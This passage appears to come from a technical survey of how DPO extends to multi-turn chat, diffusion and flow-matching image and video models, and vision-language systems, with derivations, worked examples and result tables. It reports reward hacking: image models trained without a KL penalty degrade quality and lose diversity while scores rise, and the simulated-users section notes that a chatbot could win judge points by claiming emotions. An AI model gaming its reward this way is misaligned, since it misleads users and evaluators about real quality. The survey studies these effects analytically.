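Some of the benefit may come from more varied data. Both models trained for 2,500 steps with 64 pairs per step, or 160,000 pairs each. The ordinary model therefore went through its data about 2.2 times, and the other about 1.5 times, which may have left the ordinary model more prone to overfitting. A control with 31,000 additional single-turn pairs would help separate the effects.

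The artificial mistakes are also all of one kind, which a reward model can detect by checking whether each answer matches its question. The pairs therefore don't directly teach it whether asking a relevant question now will lead to a better solution later. IterPO's Q-model learns this because its target is the eventual return.

### Simulated users and model judges

The experiments depend heavily on models to supply replies, labels or test scores.

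| Method | Other party | Source of labels | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Code interpreter | Answer check | Answer check |
| DMPO | Simulated environment | Expert against model | Environment's reward |
| TurnWise | Prewritten messages | Stronger against weaker model | GPT-4.1 |
| SDPO | GPT-4o or the agent itself | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Preference Tree Optimization | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
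| MUSIC | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Deliberately altered requests | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| IterPO | Qwen 2.5 7B | Negotiated deal | Negotiated deal |

When the same model supplies the labels and the test score, a policy can score higher by fitting that model's preferences. The SDPO experiments use rating scales on which GPT-4o agrees closely with people. In the counselling experiment, agreement with human assessments was only moderate. Its questionnaire also includes items on whether the therapist shared its feelings and made the patient feel close to it, so a chatbot could gain points by claiming emotions.

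A simulated user can also be too easy to please. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose models with suitable instructions failed to reproduce the negative and resistant behaviour of people who use Ash, a mental health chatbot. The researchers used DPO to train the simulated user instead of the chatbot.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. Each simulated message received a reward equal to the change in the discriminator's log-odds that the session was real. These rewards add up to the final log-odds minus the initial log-odds, just as changes in V add up along a response. For the two lowest-reward messages in a session, the simulator wrote eight alternatives, and the best one became the chosen message if it made the session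 look more real.

After three rounds, the discriminator was much less able to identify the simulated sessions. The rates of various chatbot failures in simulation also correlated strongly with those in real use. This comparison covered 14 chatbot models, and GPT-5 identified the failures. Zhu and colleagues include the developers of Ash, who had access to real sessions that most researchers don't have.

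Even with a realistic simulator, comparing two messages takes more simulated conversations as the conversations get longer. Suppose each user reply independently adds a variance of 1 to the return. Measuring the difference between two opening messages with a standard error of 0.5 then takes 32 conversations per message if there are four replies, and 320 if there are 40. MUSIC's test had three turns and TurnWise's conversations had at most eight. The counselling sessions averaged 34 to 44 turns, but the simulations used to label each response looked only five messages ahead.

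Jiang and colleagues designed IterPO for a series of A/B tests, in which real users talk to each new version of the model and their conversations supply the next training batch. In the published experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B simulates the users. Researchers could train one chatbot with a general-purpose simulator, another with a simulator like Zhu and colleagues', and a third on logged conversations, then randomly assign real users to the three.

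## Does DPO extend to image and video generation?

An image generator doesn't have to wait for replies it can't control, as a chatbot does, so in this respect it fits the token-level theory better. However, its outputs are continuous, and computing the probability it assigns to a finished image is impractical. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces that probability with quantities that are easy to compute. Most of the replacements are harmless in theory, but splitting the generation process into separate steps changes what the model learns.

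### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. To train one, developers mix each training image with noise:

noisy image = a_t × image + b_t × noise.

The weights a_t and b_t depend on the step number t. At t = 0 the image is clean, and at t = T it is almost pure noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image, the prompt and t. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step it uses the network's prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image, then adds a small amount of fresh noise.

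In an appendix to *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat diffusion as a decision process. The state consists of the prompt, the current noisy image and the step number, and the action is the next image. Fresh noise makes the action random, but once the model has produced that image, the next state is fully determined. In a conversation, the next state also depends on the user's reply, which the model can't predict with certainty.

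The soft values in the middle of a run therefore cancel, as they do for tokens. If the reward depends only on the finished image, and V of a finished image is defined as that reward, the implicit reward of a step is V(next image) − V(current image). Rafailov and colleagues prove, working backwards from the finished image, that each reward function again has exactly one optimal Q-function, and conclude that their theorem for tokens also applies here.

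With continuous outputs, the soft value is an integral over all possible next images, and it has to be finite. Suppose an "image" is a single number y, the reference policy draws it from a standard normal distribution, and the reward is y². The integral is finite only if β is greater than 2. With a smaller β, the exponential of the reward divided by β grows faster than the probabilities shrink, and no optimal policy exists. If the reward has an upper limit, the integral is always finite.

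The policy is also less flexible at each step. A language model can represent any distribution over the next token, but a diffusion model normally outputs only the centre of a normal distribution. If two different changes would both improve the image, the optimal distribution may have two peaks, which no normal distribution can match. Smaller steps reduce the mismatch because V is nearly linear over a short distance, and multiplying a normal density by the exponential of a linear function only shifts its centre.

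The starting noise also complicates DPO. Rafailov and colleagues' initial state contains only the prompt, which makes the starting noise the model's first action. But a sampler draws this noise from the same distribution before and after training, so the draw is luck, like a user's reply. If V is 2 after one draw and 0 after another, judges will prefer the first image 88% of the time even if the model denoised both equally well. DPO would wrongly credit the denoising steps with the difference. The starting noise doesn't cause this error if the fresh noise erases its influence, as happens in a long random run that accurately reverses the noising process.

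### From probabilities to denoising errors

A denoising path is the sequence of images from pure noise to the finished image. The probability of a path is easy to compute because it is a product of normal densities, but the probability of the finished image is hard to compute because it is the total over all paths that lead to it. *PopAlign* (2024) explains that Diffusion-DPO avoids this total by defining the reward on the path.

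The KL penalty then also applies to paths. This gives an upper bound on the divergence between the two distributions of images, since policies can take different paths to the same image. If the reward depends only on the finished image, the optimal policy is

π_opt(path) = π_ref(path) exp( r(image)/β ) / Z.

Adding up the probabilities of all the paths to one image gives the same probability as the original formula for images. The bound therefore doesn't change the optimum if the policy can represent that optimum.

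Let h be log( π(path) / π_ref(path) ). A preference dataset contains images without their paths, so the loss uses averages:

−log σ( β × average h for the chosen image − β × average h for the rejected image ).

Each average is over the paths by which the trained model could have produced the image. Up to this point, the loss follows exactly from Bradley-Terry preferences over path rewards.

Diffusion-DPO needs the first approximation because sampling those paths is intractable. Instead, it adds noise to the finished image, as in the model's original training. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes this as approximating the reverse process with the forward one. The two processes give the same paths only if the model perfectly reverses the noising.

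Rafailov and colleagues argue that different ways of sampling the intermediate images all give valid off-policy data, meaning data that the current policy did not generate. The formula for π_opt supports this, because at the optimum βh equals r(image) − β log Z for every path to the same image. The optimal policy therefore minimises the loss whichever paths the developer uses. The choice of paths can still affect the result for a model with limited parameters.

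Next, Diffusion-DPO separates the steps. As with tokens, h is a sum with one term, h_t, for each of the T steps, or T times their average. The function −log σ is convex. By Jensen's inequality, applying it to each step and averaging the results gives at least as large a value as applying it to the average. Training minimises this upper bound:

average over t of −log σ( βT × (h_t for the chosen image − h_t for the rejected image) ).

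With the bound, an update needs only one randomly chosen step instead of a complete path. But the bound equals the original loss only if all steps have the same gap, which they generally don't at the true optimum.

The last conversion turns h_t into denoising errors. Let D be the trained model's squared error in predicting the noise in an image, minus the reference model's squared error. Both models use normal distributions with the same variance, so averaging h_t over the possible next images on the noising path gives −ω_t × D, where ω_t depends on the noise level. The final loss is

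−log σ( −βTω_t × (D for the chosen image − D for the rejected image) ).

This conversion is exact, but *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) notes that developers often treat the weight as a constant. That makes some steps count more, and others less, than the derivation implies. Papers such as *Linear-DPO* (2026) and *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) still present this loss as the standard version of DPO for diffusion.

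According to *Inversion-DPO* (2025), the loss improves denoising of preferred images more than that of rejected ones. Strictly, the loss depends only on the difference, so both can get worse. With βTω_t = 100, for example, these outcomes have equal losses:

| Model | Squared error, chosen image | Squared error, rejected image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| First outcome | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.313 |
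| Second outcome | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.313 |

In the second outcome, the model has become worse at denoising even the image that the judge preferred, which is the counterpart of likelihood displacement in language models.

### One label for every step

The judge's verdict concerns the finished image, but the loss applies it to each step separately. Suppose a run has two steps, where the first sets the layout and the second fills in the details. The rejected image has an excellent layout and a badly drawn hand. With β = 1, its optimal implicit rewards might look like this:

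| Image | V at the start | V after the layout | Reward | Implicit reward of layout step | Implicit reward of detail step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejected | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

The chosen image leads by 2 in total, with a gap of −2 in the layout step and 4 in the detail step. The exact loss depends only on this total, so it is −log σ(2) = 0.127. The step-by-step loss is the average of −log σ(−4) and −log σ(8), or 2.01. It would fall to 0.127 if both steps had a gap of 1, so training on this pair discourages the good layout.

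In a large dataset, images with good layouts should win most of their comparisons, so training can still push the layout step in the right direction. But the size of the implicit reward may be wrong. Suppose two paths differ at only one of T steps and judges prefer one image with log-odds of 2. The exact loss gives that step a gap of 2, whereas the step-by-step loss gives it a gap of 2/T. Apart from factors of T, the step-by-step loss is the ADPO loss with denoising steps in place of tokens, and it has the same weakness in theory.

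According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), D3PO's objective is similar to Diffusion-DPO's, but D3PO takes the noisy intermediate images from the model's own denoising runs. This removes the mismatch between real denoising paths and artificially noised ones. D3PO doesn't by itself identify which step made an image good or bad, and it requires generating new images and having a person or an automated system compare them.

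Step-level methods replace the single label with feedback on intermediate images, and the survey reports that this improves alignment. Step-aware preference optimisation (Liang and colleagues, 2024) is one attempt to match preferences to the model's denoising performance at each step. As with conversations that share a history, the best comparison in theory is between two possible next images from the same noisy image. People can't easily judge a half-finished image, so the labels would have to come from a model or from completing each candidate several times.

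Other variants keep the final label but change the loss. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists Diffusion-KTO, which learns from single images instead of pairs; DSPO, which uses score matching; and a method by Yang and colleagues that samples some steps more often than others.

There is some evidence that denoising steps differ in importance. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model with reinforcement learning on different parts of the denoising run. The first 30% of the steps contributed disproportionately to the improvement, but training on those steps alone worked less well than training on all of them. The experiment did not use DPO, but it suggests that weighting every step equally is unlikely to be ideal.

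### Flow matching and deterministic sampling

Many newer image and video models use flow matching. In the common version, rectified flow, a noisy image is (1 − t) × image + t × noise, with t between 0 and 1. The network predicts the velocity, which is the noise minus the image. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE). It adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the finished image.

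Some diffusion samplers are deterministic too. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that DDIM, a widely used fast sampler, is a simple numerical method for solving such an equation.

The decision process then breaks down. From a given noisy image, the policy can produce only one next image, and a slightly different policy produces a different one. The ratio of their probabilities is zero or undefined, so its logarithm is undefined. A random sampler would erase the effect of the starting noise, but here that noise determines the whole reward and accounts for every difference between two images from the same model.

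The final Diffusion-DPO loss remains usable for rectified flow because it contains only prediction errors. In rectified flow, an error in the predicted velocity equals the corresponding error in the predicted noise divided by 1 − t, so a developer can put velocity errors into the same formula and absorb the extra factor into ω_t. The theoretical justification, however, is for a random sampler with the same noise levels.

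Reinforcement learning needs randomness to explore and to compute the probabilities of its own steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, provide it by converting the ODE into a stochastic differential equation (SDE). The SDE adds noise at each step, together with a correction that keeps the distribution of images at every noise level the same. Each step is then a normal distribution, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is

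(Δt/2) × ( s(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/s )² × (squared difference in velocity),

where Δt is the step size and s is the strength of the added noise.

In this formula, the KL penalty for even the smallest change grows without limit as s approaches zero and sampling becomes deterministic. With ten steps and t = 0.5, the factor in front of the squared difference is 0.16 at s = 0.7, 5.05 at s = 0.1 and 500 at s = 0.01. But Liu and colleagues found that too much noise degraded the images until the reward was zero and training failed.

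Both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO sample with an SDE during training but with an ODE during evaluation. If the original model is accurate, the two samplers produce the same distribution. Reinforcement learning could break this match, because the SDE's correction assumes that the velocity is the average difference between noise and image, while training changes the velocity to increase reward. Scores still improved greatly under ODE sampling, so any mismatch did not cancel the gains.

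### DPO against reinforcement learning for images

Flow-GRPO generates 24 images for each prompt, scores them with a reward function, and makes the sampling steps that led to above-average scores more likely. Liu and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks: arranging objects as the prompt describes, writing requested text in the image, and scoring highly on PickScore, a reward model trained on human comparisons.

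The Flow-GRPO paper compares its method with offline and online versions of Flow-DPO on the object and PickScore tasks. Flow-DPO used the highest-reward image in each group as the chosen image and the lowest-reward image as the rejected one. The offline version collected all its images from the original model, while the online version updated the model used for collection every 40 training steps. The curves show Flow-GRPO well ahead of both, with online DPO ahead of offline DPO. A search over β found that very small values could make online DPO's training collapse.

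DanceGRPO used a similar reinforcement learning method on several models. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Xue and colleagues compared it with an online version of DPO, the earlier reinforcement learning algorithm DDPO, and ReFL, which passes gradients directly through the reward model. They trained separate models on HPS-v2.1, a measure of visual appeal learned from human ratings, and on CLIP score, which measures how well the image fits the prompt.

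| Method | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| Online DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

Online DPO barely changed the scores in Xue and colleagues' experiment, although it was the second-best method in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, rewards and implementations. Xue and colleagues list training settings only for DanceGRPO, so the β used for DPO is unknown. A poorly chosen β could explain much of DPO's weak result.

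DPO also used less of the available information in the Flow-GRPO comparison. It learned from two of the 24 images in each group, and only from which of the two ranked higher, whereas GRPO used all 24 scores. The preference labels were deterministic, so β couldn't keep DPO's exact optimum near the reference policy.

GRPO also gives every step in a run the same score, but this is less of a problem than in DPO. A basic policy-gradient update is linear in the reward, so if the runs come from the current policy, random variation from later steps averages out and each step receives the right credit on average. For GRPO this is only approximate, because of its clipping and its division by the group's standard deviation. Diffusion-DPO applies a nonlinear function to every step, so its errors don't average out in the same way.

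Neither experiment tests the setting DPO was designed for, where people have compared a fixed set of images and no reward model exists. In both, the reward function that supplied the preference labels also measured the results, so the experiments show which method raised a given reward most, but not which produces images people prefer. A direct test would train DPO on human comparisons, fit a reward model to the same comparisons for GRPO, and have new judges compare the resulting images.

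### Reward hacking and loss of diversity

A model can raise its reward in ways that make the images worse. Liu and colleagues measured this by training each model with and without the KL penalty. "Quality" in the table is the DeQA score, which falls when an image has distortions or damaged textures. The score was 4.07 before training.

| Task | Task score before training | Task score without KL | Task score with KL | Quality without KL | Quality with KL |
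|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging objects | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Writing text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

The penalty preserved image quality and barely lowered the task score, though training took longer. In the PickScore task, training without the penalty did not reduce quality, but the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. An average quality score can't detect this loss of variety, because each image is scored separately.

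Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default after finding that it made little difference to performance. Yet in their examples, different random seeds tended to give similar images after training. Performance on the reward is the wrong test of whether the penalty is necessary, because the penalty is meant to preserve properties that the reward doesn't measure.

They combined rewards to deal with another form of reward hacking. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone tended to produce unnatural, "oily" images. For FLUX, a flow-matching model, it also made the images match the prompts less closely. GenEval, the third measure below, tests whether objects have the right number, colour and position.

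| Training of FLUX | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPS-v2.1 only | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Adding the CLIP score reduced the gain in HPS-v2.1 but improved the other two measures. An added reward only helps with faults it measures, so it doesn't replace the KL penalty.

A DPO policy can also drift far from its reference model, as it did in the language-model experiments, so these results don't show that DPO is safer. Because neither paper reports diversity for its DPO baselines, we can't tell from them whether DPO would lose as much variety at the same reward.

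### Video

Video models use the same denoising process on a sequence of frames. The theory doesn't change, but each sample takes much more compute to generate, which makes a fixed set of preference pairs more attractive. In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production models for visual generation relied mainly on DPO and ReFL, because earlier reinforcement learning methods became unstable at scale.

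The DanceGRPO paper applied its method to HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, using 64 GPUs compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion. VideoAlign, a reward model for video, scored visual quality and motion quality separately. Visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85, which the paper reports as gains of 56% and 181%. These percentages depend on where the scale puts zero. Adding 5 to every motion score would reduce the 181% gain to 39% without changing any video.

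VideoAlign also provided the training reward, so these scores could reflect reward hacking. But human artists preferred the trained model's videos in an evaluation with 200 prompts, which suggests the improvement was real. For SkyReels-I2V, which animates a given image, the motion score rose by 91%, and the artists again preferred the trained version. The video experiments have no DPO baseline, so they don't establish that reinforcement learning beats DPO for video.

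In the video experiments, training was unstable and led to reward hacking when samples for the same prompt began from different noise, so Xue and colleagues gave all the samples in a group the same starting noise. This fits the theory well, because V(starting noise) is then the same for every sample and differences in reward come only from the steps that the model controls. DPO pairs could share their starting noise too, provided the sampler adds noise at later steps and the loss uses the model's own paths. Diffusion-DPO discards this information because it adds fresh noise to the finished images.

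More recent work tries to reduce the computation that reinforcement learning needs. *OP-GRPO* (2026) notes that earlier GRPO methods for flow models discard their samples after each update, and proposes storing and reusing them. Other methods avoid exact probabilities, as Diffusion-DPO does. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FPO, which estimates the ratio between the new and old policies from their flow-matching losses. It also describes methods that use reward-weighted regression and need no probabilities. If these methods work well with stored samples, DPO will lose part of its computational advantage, but they will still need a reward for every sample, whereas DPO can learn directly from people's choices.

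## Does DPO work for models that combine text and images?

The theory applies differently depending on how a system combines text and images. A vision-language model reads an image and answers in text. A unified model also produces images, sometimes token by token. In other systems, a language model writes a detailed prompt and a separate diffusion model turns it into a picture.

### Answering questions about an image

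A vision-language model takes the image m as part of its prompt, along with the question q. Its output is still text, so Theorem 1 applies unchanged, and DPO can represent a reward however it depends on the image.

DPO may still fail to learn a reward that depends on the image. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. Both versions answered the questions in MMHalBench, a test for hallucinations (claims that the image doesn't support), and GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 6. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

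This result alone doesn't prove that DPO ignored the images. DPO with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement to attribute to the images. But it's easy to see how training could ignore them.

Suppose the question is always "Is there a dog in the picture?" and 90% of the training photos contain a dog. Judges prefer the correct answer 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). The reference policy answers "Yes" to 70% of photos with a dog and 30% of photos without one, and β = 1. If the implicit rewards can't depend on the photo, the best fit is the average preference for "Yes", which is 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 80.5%.

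| Policy | "Yes" with a dog | "Yes" without a dog | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 30% | 0.693 |
| DPO, rewards ignore the photo | 91% | 64% | 0.494 |
| DPO, exact optimum | 95% | 5% | 0.365 |

Ignoring the photo achieves 61% of the possible reduction in loss. The policy in the second row still uses the photo, because its reference policy does, but training has made "Yes" more likely whatever the photo shows. The model now answers "Yes" for most photos without a dog, so preference training has made it hallucinate more.

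If every question in a real dataset comes with only one image, rewards based on the text alone can fit every preference pair perfectly. The model can then minimise the loss without using the image, although it may still use it.

### Comparing images as well as answers

mDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss. Write ρ(m, y) for the implicit reward of answer y given image m and the question. The image-conditioned term keeps the chosen answer and changes the image:

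−log σ( ρ(m, y_w) − ρ(m′, y_w) ),

where m′ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. Rewards that ignore the image leave this term at 0.693. The anchor term, −log σ( ρ(m, y_w) ), rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer and so counteracts likelihood displacement.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Bunny and on LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows percentages, except for the score in the first numeric column. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain a hallucination, and "coverage" is the share of an image's objects that the responses mention.

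| Model | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucinations | Object HalBench hallucinations | AMBER hallucinations | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

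mDPO reduced hallucinations on all three tests. Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects that were really there, so part of its improvement may come from saying less. LLaVA's coverage stayed slightly above its starting value, which rules out that explanation for LLaVA.

About half of Bunny's gain over DPO on MMHalBench comes from questions with a false premise about the image, one of the eight question categories. The score for these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Scores for questions about attributes and about the environment fell slightly. Each category has only 12 questions, so results for a single category are imprecise.

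The two extra terms work much better together than apart. Adding only the anchor to DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.28 to 2.36, adding only the image-conditioned term raised it to 2.50, and adding both raised it to 2.96. A model can reduce the image-conditioned loss by making the answer less probable for both images, as long as the probability falls further for the crop. The anchor discourages this, which likely explains why the terms work better together.

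The choice of rejected image also affects the results. Using an unrelated random image gave a score of 2.81 and hallucinations in 40.7% of Object HalBench responses, compared with 27.0% for the small crop. A random image is too easy to tell apart from the original, so the model learns less about details from it.

### The normalising constant returns

In ordinary DPO, β log Z cancels because both answers have the same prompt. The image-conditioned term compares two prompts, (m, q) and (m′, q), whose normalising constants differ. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) points out that this leaves an uncontrolled offset that varies between training examples.

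In the dog example, suppose the photo contains a dog, but the crop doesn't show whether there is one. Let "Yes" and "No" have rewards of 1 and −1 with the photo, and both have a reward of 0 with the crop. For the photo, Z = 0.7e¹ + 0.3e⁻¹ = 2.013, so the optimal implicit reward of "Yes" is 1 − log Z = 0.300. For the crop, it is 0. The reward of "Yes" differs by 1 between the photo and the crop, but the offset reduces the difference in optimal implicit reward to 0.3.

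A loss that fits a gap of 1 therefore distorts the policy. With the photo, "Yes" starts at a probability of 70%, so its implicit reward can't rise above log(1/0.7) = 0.357. The rest of the gap has to come from lowering the reward for "Yes" with the crop. If the reference policy gives "Yes" a 50% probability with the crop, the trained policy can give it at most 26%, although neither answer is better there. In mDPO's data the original image is always preferred, so the loss has no finite target and keeps widening the gap.

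One way to remove the offset is to find a second image for which the other answer is correct. Let y be right for m, and y′ right for m′. A symmetrical version of the loss compares the images once for each answer, and the two offsets are then equal and opposite. They don't cancel if each comparison has its own logistic function, but they do if both go into the same one:

[ρ(m, y) − ρ(m′, y)] + [ρ(m′, y′) − ρ(m, y′)] = [ρ(m, y) − ρ(m, y′)] + [ρ(m′, y′) − ρ(m′, y)].

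The right-hand side contains two comparisons, each between two answers to the same image. Ordinary DPO can therefore also force the model to use the image, if each question in the data appears with two images that call for opposite answers. Rewards that ignore the image then give each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss stays at 0.693.

Later papers agree that comparing answers isn't enough. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this comparison can't guarantee that a model reads the image accurately. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the problem to overfitting to biases in the text, and says mDPO's altered images vary too little. Two years after mDPO, Wu, Wang and He (2026) found in *PEA-DPO* that models still often fail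 to distinguish an image from a version without its critical content. They report fewer hallucinations on three benchmarks after adding training signals about the image.

### Writing images as tokens

Some unified models process images the way they process text. A tokenizer converts the image into a sequence of codes from a finite list, the model predicts the codes one after another, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. *UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists Chameleon, Emu3 and VILA-U as examples.

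The token-level theorem applies to these models without a new proof. Adding an image code to the sequence determines the next state, just as adding a word does, and the model can compute the exact probability of the whole sequence, so DPO doesn't need the approximations used in Diffusion-DPO. The sequence can also mix words and images, since the proof doesn't depend on what a token represents.

However, the theorem is about sequences of codes, and judges see pictures. If two pictures differ only in details that the tokenizer discards, their codes are identical and DPO learns nothing from the comparison. *ARM* (2026) describes a model that generates discrete codes but decodes them with a diffusion model. If that decoder adds random noise, the same codes can produce a good picture or a bad one, which is luck in the same sense as a user's reply. Using the same noise for every picture would remove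 that randomness. Poor coverage is as much of a problem for image codes as for text.

Developers have used DPO on unified models, including Emu3 and HermesFlow. *OSPO* (2025) applies preference optimisation to models that generate images as codes, and is designed to reduce the share of training pairs in which neither image is clearly better. Other developers have used reinforcement learning. *ARM* uses GRPO with a reward model, and updates the unified model only on its image codes.

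The case where the theorem is exact may also become less common. Liu and colleagues observe that developers increasingly combine token-by-token text generation with flow matching for images. The difficulties of continuous images still apply to these models, even though one network produces both text and images.

### A prompt writer and an image generator

Rafailov and colleagues proposed a version of DPO for systems that combine text and images in an appendix to *From r to Q*. A user makes a request x. A language model rewrites it as a more detailed prompt z, and a diffusion model generates an image y from z. The system does this twice, and the user picks the better image without seeing either rewritten prompt. The preference pair still contains both prompts and both images, and training updates both models.

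Rafailov and colleagues treat the whole process as one trajectory. It begins with the tokens of z, and after the last token it continues with the denoising steps. The implicit reward adds up both parts:

β × (sum over tokens of log π(z)/π_ref(z)) + γTω_t × (reference model's denoising error − trained model's denoising error),

with the second part averaged over the denoising steps. The difference between the two trajectories' rewards goes into the usual DPO loss. The weights β and γ let the developer hold one model closer to its starting point than the other.

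It isn't obvious that DPO still works with two weights, because its derivation used only one. To check, subtract β times the KL divergence of the text and γ times that of the image from the expected reward, and solve backwards. Once z is fixed, choosing the image is an ordinary problem with weight γ, and its best attainable score is

V(x, z) = γ log Σ_y π_ref(y|z) exp( r(x, y)/γ ).

(For continuous images the sum is an integral over denoising paths.) The prompt writer then faces an ordinary problem with weight β, in which V(x, z) is the reward:

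V(x) = β log Σ_z π_ref(z|x) exp( V(x, z)/β ).

The optimal log-ratios follow as before:

- text: β log( π_opt(z|x)/π_ref(z|x) ) = V(x, z) − V(x)
- image: γ log( π_opt(y|z)/π_ref(y|z) ) = r(x, y) − V(x, z)

Adding the two lines cancels V(x, z) and leaves r(x, y) − V(x). Both trajectories start from the same request, so V(x) cancels when we compare them. The exact log-ratios therefore reproduce the preferences for any positive β and γ.

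For example, suppose the writer chooses a vague or a detailed prompt, each with a reference probability of 0.5. The image matches the request 20% of the time after the vague prompt and 60% of the time after the detailed one. The reward is 2 for a match and 0 otherwise. The weights are β = 1 and γ = 2.

| Prompt | Image | Reward | Text part | Image part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Matches | 2 | −0.496 | 1.409 | 0.913 |
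| Vague | Doesn't match | 0 | −0.496 | −0.591 | −1.087 |
| Detailed | Matches | 2 | 0.330 | 0.583 | 0.913 |
| Detailed | Doesn't match | 0 | 0.330 | −1.417 | −1.087 |

Each sum equals the reward minus V(x), where V(x) = 1.087. The image generator gets more credit for a match after the vague prompt, where a match was less likely, than after the detailed one. The optimal system chooses the detailed prompt 70% of the time and produces a match 68% of the time, up from 40%.

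The derivation's result is exact only if the rewritten prompt z preserves everything in the original request x that affects the reward, or if the generator also sees x. The appendix doesn't mention this condition, which matters because the user judges the image against x while the generator sees only z. If one user means the animal and another means the car, and the writer turns both requests into "a photo of a jaguar", no generator can serve both. In Liu and colleagues' decision process, the image steps depend on both the original prompt and the text written after it.

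Training both models also accounts for randomness in the image generator. *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trains only the prompt writer, using a vision-language model's own judgments of the images. For the writer, the generator's randomness is then like an unpredictable reply. In the example, the two prompts have average rewards of 0.4 and 1.2, so the best writer for a fixed generator chooses the detailed prompt 69% of the time. If judges compare one image per prompt, DPO learns to choose it 65% of the time. The joint objective treats the denoising steps as actions with their own log-ratios, so only the starting noise is left unaccounted for.

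### The approximation in the image part

The text part of the joint loss is exact, since a language model's log-probabilities are easy to compute. The image part uses the same approximations as Diffusion-DPO. Because both parts go into the same logistic function, errors in the image part also affect the training of the language model that writes the prompts.

In the earlier pair of images, the chosen one had a gap of −2 in the layout step and 4 in the detail step. If the prompts add a gap of 1, the total is 3, and the pair's weight in the text gradient should be σ(−3), or 0.047, leaving out the factor β. An update that samples one of the two steps and doubles its gap instead gets a total of −3 or 9, so the weight is 0.953 or 0.0001, which averages 0.476. The prompt writer's gradient is therefore about ten times too large on average, even though its own log-probabilities are correct. Averaging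 over all the steps before applying the logistic function, as the appendix's formula does, avoids this error but requires much more computation.

The appendix contains no experiment, only an example in which the request is for a Minotaur in the streets of New York. The rejected image shows a bull, even though the rewritten prompt described "the body of a man and the head of a bull". The chosen image came from a more descriptive prompt, which the generator followed more closely. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that joint training could teach the prompt writer to produce prompts the generator can follow, and the generator to follow them. They propose the same approach for video systems in which a language model writes latent tokens and a diffusion model decodes them into frames.

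### Later experiments with joint training

Several later projects trained text and images together, but with GRPO instead of the DPO loss. *UniRL-Zero* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connected a language model to a diffusion model and tested the result on the automatic benchmark GenEval. The score was 0.69 before reinforcement learning, 0.80 after training on images alone, and 0.85 when the language model first wrote an improved prompt and the reward trained both models. Most of the last increase came from better object placement, where the score rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The version with improved prompts also had some extra fine-tuning beforehand, so joint training may not account for the whole increase.

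*PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, describes a system closer to the one in the appendix. It trained a separate 3-billion-parameter prompt writer alongside the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Both models learned from the same reward, but no gradients passed between them. The GenEval score rose from 0.66 for the original generator to 0.94 without the prompt writer and 0.97 with it. Training the two models together took about half as many generated images as training the generator alone to reach a comparable score.

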